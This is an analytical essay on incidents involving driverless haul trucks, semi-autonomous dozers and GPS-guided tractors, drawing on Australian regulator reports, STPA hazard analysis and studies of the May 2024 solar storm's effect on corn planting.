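Injuries fell from about 233 per million hours with crewed trucks to 6 with driverless ones. Most of the injuries in crewed trucks were to backs, shoulders and necks, caused by rough roads and by heavy rocks landing in the tray, and these can't happen when nobody is in the truck. The same data could therefore support a claim that driverless trucks were a tenth safer, counting incidents, or nearly forty times safer, counting injuries.

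Lane departures, by contrast, increased. Some of the increase probably comes from record-keeping, since the control system can detect every crossing of a virtual line, whereas a driver who drifts a little leaves no trace. But the study also found that wet and slippery roads contributed to 116 of the driverless incidents, about 27%. A driver can see rain, slow down and warn the others, but the driverless trucks couldn't detect a wet road and relied on people to enter lower speed limits for the affected stretches. Early on, these limits also caused problems, because a truck doing 60 km/h would brake abruptly when it reached a 20 km/h zone.

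Lost communications contributed to another 38 incidents, often because a truck stopped suddenly and left its lane. Three times, the fleet was out of action for an extended period. These outages were more costly than dangerous, but a mine with separate drivers would seldom have this kind of shared failure.

Pascoe and colleagues studied one mine with one product, and acknowledge that staff may not have reported every incident. They also had trouble finding the driverless trucks' incidents at first, because the mine had filed many of them as financial losses rather than under health and safety. That is understandable when an empty truck slides into a bank and hurts nobody, but anyone who counted only safety incidents would have overestimated how well the driverless trucks were doing.

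### Company comparisons and public records

The mining companies' own figures are more favourable. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) compares Rio Tinto's surface mines with and without driverless trucks. The driverless sites had about 0.27 near-miss collisions involving trucks per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at the crewed sites. BHP has claimed 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines with crewed trucks.

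These comparisons are between different mines, so other differences between the mines could explain part of the gap. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and that its sites elsewhere may differ in other ways. Near misses are hard to count consistently. A driverless truck keeps a record when it brakes for another vehicle, while a driver may not mention a close call, so the true difference could be larger than reported. The companies chose what to publish, and outsiders can't check from the presentations which events they counted. It is reasonable to believe that driverless trucks collide less often, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

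Regulators' records describe individual incidents in some detail but don't give the hours driven, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road. In 18, the largest group, a crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's reserved path, and seven of those incidents ended in a collision.

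Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who sorted the same summaries, attribute a minority of the incidents, ten, to failures of mechanical or electrical components. A few of the others had little to do with automation, such as a lightning strike that made a tyre explode. Without automation, that truck would normally have had a driver in it, so automation may have prevented a serious injury.

Several of the 18 encroachments involved the screens meant to prevent them. One driver came within about four metres of a truck while absorbed in a screen mounted between the front seats, outside the normal field of view. In another case, the driver of a light vehicle went through an intersection less than ten metres from a turning truck and didn't stop or report it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, which it did. Good braking on ordinary days makes this behaviour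 more tempting, but the researchers add that it could easily cause a death if the truck were losing traction.

The summaries also omit most incidents. They list ten losses of traction across the whole state over eleven years, while Jimblebar alone recorded 190 lane departures in five years. Mines have to report only certain kinds of incident, and most of these departures presumably ended with the truck stopped harmlessly outside its lane. Records of them would still help engineers see how often the trucks meet conditions they handle badly.

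Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incident records and found detailed ones only in Australian jurisdictions. They also examined data on 91,957 injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020, and found none that involved automated mining equipment. The best public evidence on the safety of driverless haul trucks therefore comes from Australia, although most of the trucks are now in China, and it dates from years when the fleets were much smaller.

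### Collisions between trucks, and after a lost signal

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck was reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine when its communications failed. It stopped, as designed. When the connection came back, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was. It then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree, and conclude that there was some kind of error involving communications between the truck and the control room.

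The executive's statement may be true in the sense that no component broke. It is harder to accept for the system as a whole, because a truck detected an obstacle and then hit it. No driver was present, but someone could have been hurt if an occupied vehicle had been parked there.

Five weeks later, on 16 March, an unloaded driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction after heavy rain, left its lane and hit a loaded truck coming the other way. BHP blamed the rain. In February 2020, also after rain, a driverless truck touched the back of another on a ramp at a Western Australian pit. No one was at risk in either collision because the trucks had no one aboard.

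It isn't clear that drivers would have done better. Haight and Burgess-Limerick acknowledge that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than crewed ones. They think an experienced and alert driver would possibly, perhaps probably, have noticed the state of the road and adjusted. The lane records from Jimblebar also support this view, though slides may not have been reported equally for the two kinds of truck.

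The same sequence of events as at Christmas Creek occurred in August 2023 at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes the case. When the driverless trucks lost communications, the operator of a crewed excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. The operator was returning to the cab when the connection came back. A truck waiting to load began reversing towards the excavator and hit it before the operator could swing the boom clear. The collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder but injured nobody.

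Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The mining union's safety representative, Jason Hill, called the incident a failure of safety systems that had exposed a worker to serious harm. Both statements can be true. Stopping when the signal drops is the easier part of failing safely. The trucks also have to start again, and by then people may have climbed down from their machines because everything had stopped. The inspectorate sensibly told mines to review their procedures for restarting after outages, though Christmas Creek had already shown the need for this.

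Public information since May 2021 is patchy. In its *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025), WorkSafe WA, the state's current safety regulator, calls traffic management a critical risk and says vehicle incidents happen too often. It groups the lessons under light vehicles, haulage vehicles, mobile plant and traffic management, with no separate heading for driverless trucks. On 24 July 2026, a haul truck with a driver collided with a light vehicle before dawn on a haul road at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing the light vehicle's passenger, according to RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).

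None of the accounts of the truck collisions at Christmas Creek, Jimblebar and Goonyella mentions an injury. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the risk of death, because deaths were already rare. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, before driverless trucks were common. At that rate, about one every two and a half years, several years could pass without a death even if automation had made no difference.

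### One controller and 25 trucks

Driverless haul trucks leave some of the drivers' work to people. For *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), Pascoe and colleagues interviewed 25 employees of a Western Australian mine about the remaining tasks, which included building the virtual mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected and calling trucks in to be loaded. People did these tasks partly by improvising, because the system's designers hadn't anticipated every situation.

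Much of this falls to the controller, who runs the fleet from a room at the mine or in a distant city. In an interview for Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), one controller said that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one colleague to build the virtual roads. The controller said that 40 drivers at a crewed mine could think for themselves, but that now the work "doesn't stop; it's relentless".

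A controller who did nothing but watch trucks, dividing the time equally, would spend 2.4 minutes an hour on each of the 25. With the 100 trucks per operator that CiDi described to Reuters, each would get 36 seconds. Controllers must also answer the radio and telephone, deal with people who walk in, grant access to parts of the site and plan the trucks' work. They may face a network outage, a sliding truck and a broken-down machine at the same time.

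The fleet's response to rain depends heavily on this one controller. Before the trucks slow down on a wet ramp, someone in the pit has to notice the water and call the control room. The controller then has to be free to answer, understand which stretch is affected, and make sure the right speed limit is entered. Until then, every truck keeps using the ramp at its usual speed. In a crewed fleet, each driver who reached the ramp would have a chance to notice the water, and the first to notice could warn the rest.

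Controllers can also introduce errors. At Jimblebar, trucks still sometimes tipped their loads at the crusher on a red light. This happened when a truck had failed to complete its assignment and a controller remotely ordered it to tip without checking the light. A control room has a great deal of information available, but Pascoe and colleagues distinguish available information from information that someone actually observes.

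Controller jobs are hard to fill. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a shortage of controllers increases the workload of those who remain, they burn out and leave, and mines can't spare staff for training. They quote a researcher who visited several control rooms and saw controllers work up to six hours, and sometimes an entire shift, without a break, even to use the toilet. Often nobody was available to take over. The 12-hour shifts frequently ran longer.

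Some of this workload has causes other than automation. All the controllers this researcher interviewed had to write manual reports on their shifts, even though the fleet software could record most of the same information. A mine could drop that task immediately or hire more controllers, although hiring would use up some of the savings from removing drivers. These are familiar problems of staffing and job design, and a fleet could have them whether its trucks followed rules or had learned to drive. They become more serious as fleets grow, because companies usually make a larger fleet profitable by giving each person more machines.

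### The code, the standards and the rain

Western Australia had guidance for these trucks years before the 2019 collisions. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice, which advises mines on how to meet their legal duties but is not itself law. Courts may use it as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, and a mine may use a different method if it is at least as safe. Any mine introducing driverless equipment also had to submit a plan to the regulator, covering matters such as the system's limits and how the mine would handle emergencies.

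The code recommends avoiding some risks altogether by not starting or not continuing an activity, and gives the example "cease operations during adverse weather". Its list of potential risks includes sliding and skidding, trucks leaving their lanes and entering the path of another vehicle, lost communications, and restarting a truck remotely without knowing enough about its surroundings. The code therefore covered the main factors in the Jimblebar, Christmas Creek and Goonyella incidents four to eight years before they happened.

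This is easy to overstate, because a list that includes fire, human error and natural phenomena will cover most accidents in some fashion. The advice on weather doesn't specify how much rain is too much, how to measure it or who should stop the trucks. Mines in the Pilbara also wet their roads to keep down dust, and several of the slides happened on roads that a water cart had just sprayed, so stopping work in bad weather would not have prevented those. Still, engineers had identified the hazard. They lacked a dependable way for the trucks, or the people in charge of them, to tell when a road had become too slippery.

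Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in the state, has defended this open-ended approach, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. He prefers that each mine assess its own risks, because detailed rules could hold back the technology. Hill, the union representative, wants Queensland's mining safety law updated for automation, with clear guidance on starting machines safely. O'Loughlin's approach suits decisions about rain, since roads and slopes differ from mine to mine. Restarting after an outage seems better suited to a firm rule, since probably no mine should let a truck move until someone has confirmed that nobody is on foot nearby.

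More surprisingly, the code states that it does not apply to remote operations centres, although companies have increasingly moved their controllers into them. WorkSafe's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly, in its coverage of Goonyella, that the regulator was reviewing the code to reflect newer safety laws and changes in technology.

ISO 17757, the main international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, was still in preparation when the Western Australian code came out. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the 2019 edition, which sets safety requirements for the machines and for the systems and infrastructure they depend on. The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, drew on the Western Australian code for its 2019 guideline on introducing autonomous systems. Its 2020 guideline on functional safety was written to help suppliers and mines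 agree on who must show that each protective function works.

The general standard behind such work is IEC 61508, which the code also lists. It grades protective functions by *safety integrity level*. At level 2, a function in frequent or continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A truck that ran for 6,000 hours a year at exactly that limit would have such a failure about once in 167 years, but a fleet of 500 would have three a year. A dangerous failure causes an accident only if someone or something is in the way, but a target that seems very strict for one machine may still be too loose for a large fleet. Ordinary engineering can solve this by setting a target for the whole fleet and calculating the limit for each truck from it.

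Reliability targets are less useful for a truck on a wet ramp, where braking hard may be the wrong response however reliable the brakes are. Under the code, driverless operations need more than reliable parts. They should be at least as safe as crewed ones could reasonably be, even when communications fail. Jimblebar's trucks easily met that test on injuries, but probably not on keeping to their lanes when the road was wet.

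Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the existing standards and guidelines don't adequately cover the people in the system. They want mines to require suppliers to provide a plan for integrating people and machines, covering areas such as staffing, training, screen design and health. The work would start when a mine first defines what it needs and continue through design, commissioning and daily operation, with checks that the system is meeting its goals. They also report that manufacturers tell mines little about what a software update changes, so each mine has to test the update itself before installing it.

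## Collisions in which every part worked as designed

At Christmas Creek and Goonyella, driverless trucks stopped safely when they lost their signal, then hit something when they started moving again. On 29 December 2019, at an open pit in Western Australia, two stopped trucks started moving just as workers were about to board them, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mine safety regulator at the time.

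The incident began when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two trucks stopped, and staff assumed that they and other vehicles in the area had lost their network connection. A truck without a connection can't drive itself, so the mine sent two workers to drive the trucks away by hand. Someone also gave instructions to switch off the vehicles nearby.

In fact, both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because light vehicles near them had lost contact. The virtual boundaries around those vehicles were holding the trucks in *exception mode*, with the brakes on. As the workers approached, somebody switched off the last disconnected vehicle. Its boundary vanished, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One worker got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

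DMIRS lists three direct causes. The workers tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not recognise exception mode, and switching off the light vehicles let the trucks resume. It also lists several contributory causes. Nobody had *suspended* the trucks, which is the only way to make them safe to approach. People did not clearly understand what trucks do in each mode, and the workers had not looked at the lights that show a truck's mode. The network had little backup, and staff could override functions meant as critical safety controls. Earlier communication problems may have made the workers less alert to danger. The trucks also did not detect a person about to board.

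The trailer did break down, but the trucks, boundaries and horns all worked as their designers intended. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use the incident as an example of people losing control of a situation while every system functions as designed.

### Two ways to look for hazards

In failure-based hazard analysis, engineers list a system's parts, ask how each could fail and how often, and combine the answers into a risk estimate for the whole system. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), they start from each part and work out what its failure would do. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it.

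The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident in which moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers can interrupt this sequence at any step, for instance by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank. This approach works when parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and when they fail randomly enough for engineers to estimate a failure rate. It works badly for problems such as a worker's mistaken belief that a truck is offline.

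The handbook also describes a day when rental cars halted Washington state's ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The devices disabled the cars during the crossing, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. Checking each car and each ferry for faults would not have revealed the problem.

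Leveson's method, STPA, suits problems like this because it identifies when a command would be dangerous even if the machine carried it out perfectly. Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. VTT, a Finnish research centre, defines a *loss* as the result of an accident and a *hazard* as a preceding state that designers can eliminate or control. The *control structure* is a diagram of who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what feedback returns.

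*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists the ways a control action, or command, can be unsafe: it is given when it shouldn't be, not given when it should be, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. People and software choose commands using an internal model of the system, which Thomas (2018) calls a *process model*. Feedback keeps this model up to date, so missing feedback can lead a sensible person to give a dangerous command.

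### An STPA of the boarding incident

Engineers normally use STPA before anything has gone wrong, and use a related method, CAST, for accidents that have already happened. Applying STPA to a known near miss makes the analysis look easier than it would have been beforehand, but the regulator's account has enough detail to show how the method works.

The loss to prevent is a worker's death or injury. The hazard is a person on foot close to a truck that can start moving by itself. This hazard existed as soon as the workers came near the trucks, and would have existed even if the trucks had never moved. The resulting safety constraint is that no truck may be able to move by itself while anyone on foot is close to it.

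The people directing the recovery are at the top of the control structure and give instructions to the workers and the drivers of light vehicles. The control system gives the trucks their assignments and permission to move. A worker can suspend a truck, or board it and switch it to manual mode. Feedback comes from the lights on the trucks, the screens in vehicles and the control room, and the radio.

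Drawing the structure shows that switching off a light vehicle was, in effect, a command to the trucks, because only the vehicle's boundary was holding them back. The people at the mine had apparently missed this, and the person who switched off the last vehicle had no reason to think of it as a command.

| Command | Who or what gives it | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the trucks | The workers or the control room | Nobody gave the command before the workers approached |
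| Board the trucks | The people directing the recovery | The trucks could still move by themselves |
| Switch off nearby vehicles | The people directing the recovery | The command came too early, with workers beside the trucks |
| Resume the last assignment | The control system | Workers were beside the trucks |

The human commands were all consistent with a belief that the trucks were offline. The workers could have corrected that belief by looking at the trucks' lights, but they did not. DMIRS does not state whether the control room's screens showed why the trucks had stopped. The control system's process model was also incomplete, because the system received information about vehicles through the boundaries but none about the two people on foot.

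The trucks' sensors could not be relied on to fill that gap either. Mining staff knew in 2021 that such a truck, when recovering from exception mode, usually travels some distance before it recognises obstacles again, as Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues record in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*.

The analysis suggests at least four requirements:

- Nobody approaches a stopped truck until someone has suspended it and the truck has shown this with a signal that people can see from a safe distance.
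- A truck that stopped because of lost communications stays stopped until a person confirms that the area is clear.
- The control system warns anyone who is about to switch off a vehicle whose boundary is holding a truck.
- The control room's screens show why each truck has stopped.

Suspending the trucks before anyone approached would have prevented the near miss. Both trucks were still connected, so they could have received the command to suspend. A truck that really was offline could not, so the workers would need another way to stop it, such as a portable stop device.

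Making the trucks wait for a person's confirmation before restarting would also have worked. But driverless trucks brake for crewed vehicles all the time, and a controller with 25 trucks could not approve every restart, so the requirement covers only stops caused by lost communications.

DMIRS reached similar conclusions without publishing an STPA. It told mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck, and to make sure people in the field can recognise those states. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, or having the trucks follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to board them.

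None of this needs an idea from alignment research. Preventing a machine from starting while someone is working on it is one of the most familiar precautions in industry. The closest link to alignment is that the control system treated a missing boundary as a sign that the road was clear, even though a boundary also disappears when somebody switches a vehicle off. Reward hacking depends on similar gaps between a signal and what it is supposed to indicate, but the trucks did not search for this gap or learn to exploit it, and a programmer could close it by making the software distinguish the two cases.

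### A turning loop and a restarted truck

On 16 August 2014, during a night shift at a Western Australian mine, a controller sent a driverless truck around a turning loop so it could line up under an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked its entrance on the ground or told drivers what it was for, so the driver of a water cart coming the other way did not expect the truck to turn right across the cart's path.

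The cart had a screen for following the truck's path. Its driver tried to swerve, and the truck detected the cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The regulator blamed how the mine planned roads and introduced changes.

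In STPA terms, the mine released the loop too early. The obvious requirement is that the control system not send a truck down a new road until someone in the pit has confirmed that the markings are in place. A more reliable truck would not have helped, because this one followed its map correctly.

On 3 October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at another open pit. The mine set up a single lane so other trucks could pass. A worker came to move the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a truck coming from behind.

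Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that after the truck was started by hand, there was a delay before it began broadcasting its position. Nothing in the cab indicated this delay, and the driver couldn't see the truck behind. Until the broadcast began, the passing truck had no boundary to brake for. A cab light that came on once the broadcast had begun would have given the driver the missing feedback. Keeping the brakes locked until then would be a stronger remedy.

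Confusion over modes can also cause an accident when someone is already in the cab. In June 2014, an employee calibrating a driverless truck accidentally switched it to manual, and 15 seconds later it mounted a roadside bank.

### Three dozers and an excavator at Wilpinjong

At Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, dozers expose the coal by pushing away the rock above it. Each dozer works in a strip of ground called a slot, pushing rock forward and then reversing to the back for the next load. The mine equipped its first dozer to do this semi-autonomously in 2015 and had four by 2018. On 27 May 2019, one of them reversed into an occupied excavator. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the accident in detail.

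The operator sat in a trailer, assigned each dozer to a slot and drove its first push by remote control. The dozer then repeated the job on its own until it had finished or had made 12 passes without intervention. After 12 passes, the operator had to reconnect before the dozer could continue.

An excavator also had to clear the ground between the slots and the *highwall*, the rock face behind them. Normally the excavator worked in one half of the work area and the dozers in the other, and then they swapped. The excavator built a bank of loose rock, called a windrow, across the back of the slots. A rule also prohibited crewed machines from entering a slot where a dozer was working.

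Two virtual fences surrounded the area, which was about 300 metres long and contained 30 slots. The outer fence set off an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, but did not stop the vehicle. The inner fence stopped any semi-autonomous dozer from leaving. Neither fence protected a crewed machine already inside the area, and the excavator was inside throughout the shift.

That day, a trainee was running three dozers under an experienced operator's supervision. After lunch, they discussed the afternoon's work with the excavator operator but did not say where each dozer was. The excavator operator thought all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still working in slot 16, towards the north.

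At 1:30 pm, the excavator started moving south along the highwall, behind a windrow that hid the dozer. About ten minutes later, it reached the end of the windrow and moved into slot 16. The operator in the trailer had been watching another dozer and had just switched to a third to find out why it had stopped pushing. The dozer in slot 16 finished a push, reversed and hit the back of the excavator.

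The impact pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall. The dozer hit it several more times because its software was still steering towards a point behind the excavator. The dozer's tracks began to slip, and after five seconds of slipping the system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator had tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. The operator was unhurt but needed help getting out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

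The dozer was trying to reach the target its operator had given it, though a machine that keeps ramming an obstacle may look like the single-minded AI of alignment thought experiments. It lacked information about the excavator, and its only relevant stopping rule was for slipping tracks.

Wilpinjong only partly fits the pattern of an accident without failures. The dozer worked as programmed, but a damaged sensor had disabled equipment on the excavator that could have shown its position to the operator in the trailer. The windrow also ended too soon, supervisors had missed the gap, and nobody had reset the cameras that overlooked the area.

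The NSW Resources Regulator also found that the mine, in its risk assessment, had not considered whether more dozers, moving more often, needed extra protection. The mine had identified collision avoidance for crewed machines as a possible safeguard but decided that it was not reasonably practicable. A preliminary investigation found no material breach of safety law.

After the collision, the mine installed such a system on the excavator. It raises an alarm when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters that dozer's slot. Crewed machines must now stay at least two slots from a working dozer, and everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop all dozers within 400 metres.

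With these measures in place, the mine no longer needs windrows to separate the machines. But unlike a bank of rock, the new boundaries depend on precise satellite positioning, as the dozers do. Staff can also override an active stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer, which is useful but creates another opportunity for a mistake.

### Which methods find these hazards

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues discuss the boarding near miss and the 2018 ramp collision together and conclude that failure-based methods are not enough for complex systems with autonomous parts. They want mines to add methods such as STPA.

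Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, so independent evidence matters. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) partly supports their claim. People using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21% higher than those using fault trees. But they took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users, which is evidence against the claim of lower cost.

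Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test for mining, described in *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining*. They held three one-day workshops, one each on driverless haulage, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely controlled processing plant. Each group of eight or nine people from the industry tried four methods and then rated them from one to five. The ratings are in the researchers' full report.

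| Method | What analysts ask | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID, an ordinary hazard identification session | What could go wrong, and why? | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks how serious failures are | How could each component fail to do its job? | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| SAfER | How might people really go about the task? | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | When would each command be unsafe? | 3.83 | 3.25 |

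Hassall and colleagues concluded that no method was significantly more effective than the others, and suggested combining them. The small differences in the table mean little. The researchers did not collect the final surveys from the haulage workshop, so the scores come from at most nine people, none of whom rated the methods on driverless trucks. Hassall also developed SAfER, the method that scored highest. The scores measure participants' opinions of each method, which may not match how many hazards it found.

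According to the notes from the haulage workshop, participants in the ordinary HAZID session listed the hazard of a person approaching a truck that then moves off. The causes they gave included the truck recovering from exception mode and a worker failing to suspend it. In the FMECA session, they treated suspending a truck as a function that could fail because someone might forget to do it or pick the wrong truck. STPA also led them to the missing suspend command. Participants therefore identified the main mistake in the boarding near miss with all three methods.

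This seems to count against the view that only STPA can find such hazards, but the timing makes it hard to tell. The workshop took place on 25 May 2021, 17 months after the near miss and the day after DMIRS approved its incident report for release. Participants said that HAZID depends on knowledgeable people who remember past events. An ordinary session in early December 2019 might have missed the problem.

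Participants in the STPA noted that people could approach a truck with a fault without suspending it, after talking to the control room and checking the truck's lights. They warned that someone might misunderstand either source and assume that a dangerous truck was safe. This was almost exactly the weakness behind the near miss. They gave it a high priority but left the space for a recommendation blank.

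The work was an enforceable condition of a safety undertaking that Maules Creek Coal gave after an incident in April 2018, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *New report explores automation risk in mining*.

A Swedish study shows how much a risk analysis depends on what analysts include in the system. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) examined a planned fleet of vehicles for moving material in an underground mine, some of which people could drive remotely. They began with a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machinery, then widened it to include security threats and deliberate or accidental misuse.

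The wider analysis easily revealed new hazards that the original had missed because it did not count their root causes as failures. Engineers also usually certify such vehicles one at a time, which makes it easier to miss problems that arise between them. Hänninen and colleagues do not say how many new hazards they found, and they did not test STPA. But once they had broadened the analysis, they were able to assign the new hazards safety integrity levels under the same standard and propose protections for them.

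Burgess-Limerick and colleagues are therefore right if "failure-based" means looking only for broken parts. That kind of analysis would have found no fault in the truck that hit the water cart while following its map. Their conclusion is less convincing as a criticism of ordinary mine risk assessment, which can include human mistakes and misunderstandings. They cite the workshop study when they call for methods such as STPA, but that study found no method clearly better than the others.

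More importantly, STPA is itself a safety engineering method, so a shortage of it is not a shortage of alignment research. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and defence. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes adding it to the functional safety process for a fully automated vehicle at Continental, a car parts maker. The Global Mining Guidelines Group criticises functional safety on its own as too "techno-centric" in its *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023), whose project leaders included people from Rio Tinto and BHP. The group asks mines to consider the whole system, including training, software updates and the design of people's jobs.

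*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using STPA, a method from safety engineering, to look for hazards in the most advanced AI models. It is less certain to work there, because analysts have to list a system's commands and decide when each one is unsafe. That is manageable for a truck that can be told to go, stop, suspend or resume, but it would be much harder for a machine that could work out new ways to do its job.

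In some of these four incidents, finding the hazard was easier than acting on it. The mine at Wilpinjong had decided against collision avoidance, and a better method of analysis would have helped only if it had changed that decision.

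## Satellite-guided tractors in the solar storm of May 2024

The mining accidents each involved a few machines at one site. On 10 May 2024, a storm in the upper atmosphere caused a common-cause failure across a region, when it disrupted the steering of tractors from North Dakota to Georgia in a single afternoon in the middle of corn planting.

### How a correction signal steers a planter

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals cross the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air that delays them by a varying amount. A receiver working alone can be off by metres, which is too inaccurate for planting corn in rows typically 30 inches (76 cm) apart.

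Engineers achieve centimetre accuracy by comparing measurements from receivers that are close together, a method that *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) traces to surveying. In this method, called *real-time kinematic* (RTK) positioning, a base station at a precisely known location calculates the error in each satellite's signal and radios a correction to nearby tractors. If the ionosphere adds 5 metres to a satellite's apparent distance at both the base station and the tractor, the correction cancels the error. But if the ionosphere is patchy and adds 5 metres at the base station and 9 at the tractor, an error of 4 metres remains. Other tractors get their corrections by satellite, from more widely spread ground stations, and are usually somewhat less precise.

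With a corrected position, the tractor steers itself along parallel lines, while the driver turns it at the ends of the field and avoids obstacles. The planter uses the same position to shut off individual rows so that it doesn't sow the same ground twice. US farmers use automated guidance on 72% of planted acreage, according to figures cited in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025). Before guidance, an arm on the planter scratched a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Guidance made these markers unnecessary, and planters have since become so wide that markers may no longer be practical.

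The May 2024 storm, later named after the space weather scientist Jennifer Gannon, was the strongest in 20 years. It began when several clouds of material from the sun reached Earth. Energetic particles knocked electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and the electron content above parts of the corn belt rose from less than 10 total electron content units to more than 60. The increase was also uneven, so satellite signals passing through the upper atmosphere bent, slowed and flickered, sometimes so badly that receivers lost track of satellites.

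### Three days in May

The first reports of GPS problems came from North Dakota at about 3 pm Central time on 10 May, then from further south. At 5 pm, LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer with 20 stores in Nebraska and Kansas, texted its customers that every level of GPS was having trouble. At 6:30 pm, it advised them to switch off RTK and rely on corrections sent by satellite. By the next morning, the dealer believed those corrections were "extremely compromised" too. Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers* reprints the messages in full.

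Switching off the most precise system made sense because the base stations were sending out corrections that the storm had spoiled. Tractors that followed them shifted sideways or changed heading abruptly. In one case, the dealer found a 10-inch gap between neighbouring passes while the receiver showed a value that normally means good accuracy. That value measures how well the satellites are spread across the sky, so it can look excellent even when the signals are distorted. The haul truck at Christmas Creek could detect that it had lost communications and stop, but these receivers were still getting signals and had no reliable indication of the error.

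Many farmers stopped planting. "All the tractors are sitting at the ends of the field," Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska farmer, said in 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*. Farmers in North Dakota told the US government's Space Weather Prediction Center that their tractors were 10 feet off and going in circles, according to FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*. Others looked for a broken part until they talked to friends who had the same problem. According to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, the centre had warned airlines and electric utilities about the storm but did not know how it would affect farmers.

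The best measurements come from Younas, Nishimura and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio‐Temporal Evolution of Mid‐Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*. They used close to 100 research receivers fixed to the ground, so any apparent movement was an error. Errors reached 70 metres in the central United States and 10 to 20 metres in the southwest on 10 May, and still reached 10 metres on 11 May. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, but conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025).

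The 70-metre error is a maximum from a positioning method that doesn't use a nearby base station, so it doesn't measure how far tractors went off course. The researchers also tried a method closer to RTK, which became unstable at about the time farmers reported outages. The evidence from tractors themselves is a handful of reports, such as the 10-inch error in Nebraska or Kansas and the 10-foot error in North Dakota.

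### Estimating the loss

Losing an afternoon mattered because rain had already delayed planting. *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million* (Castillo, 2024) reported that US farmers had planted 49% of their corn by 12 May, compared with 60% a year earlier. Corn planted late yields less, and a farm that loses four hours in mid-May may have to make them up at the end of the planting season, when the yield loss is greatest.

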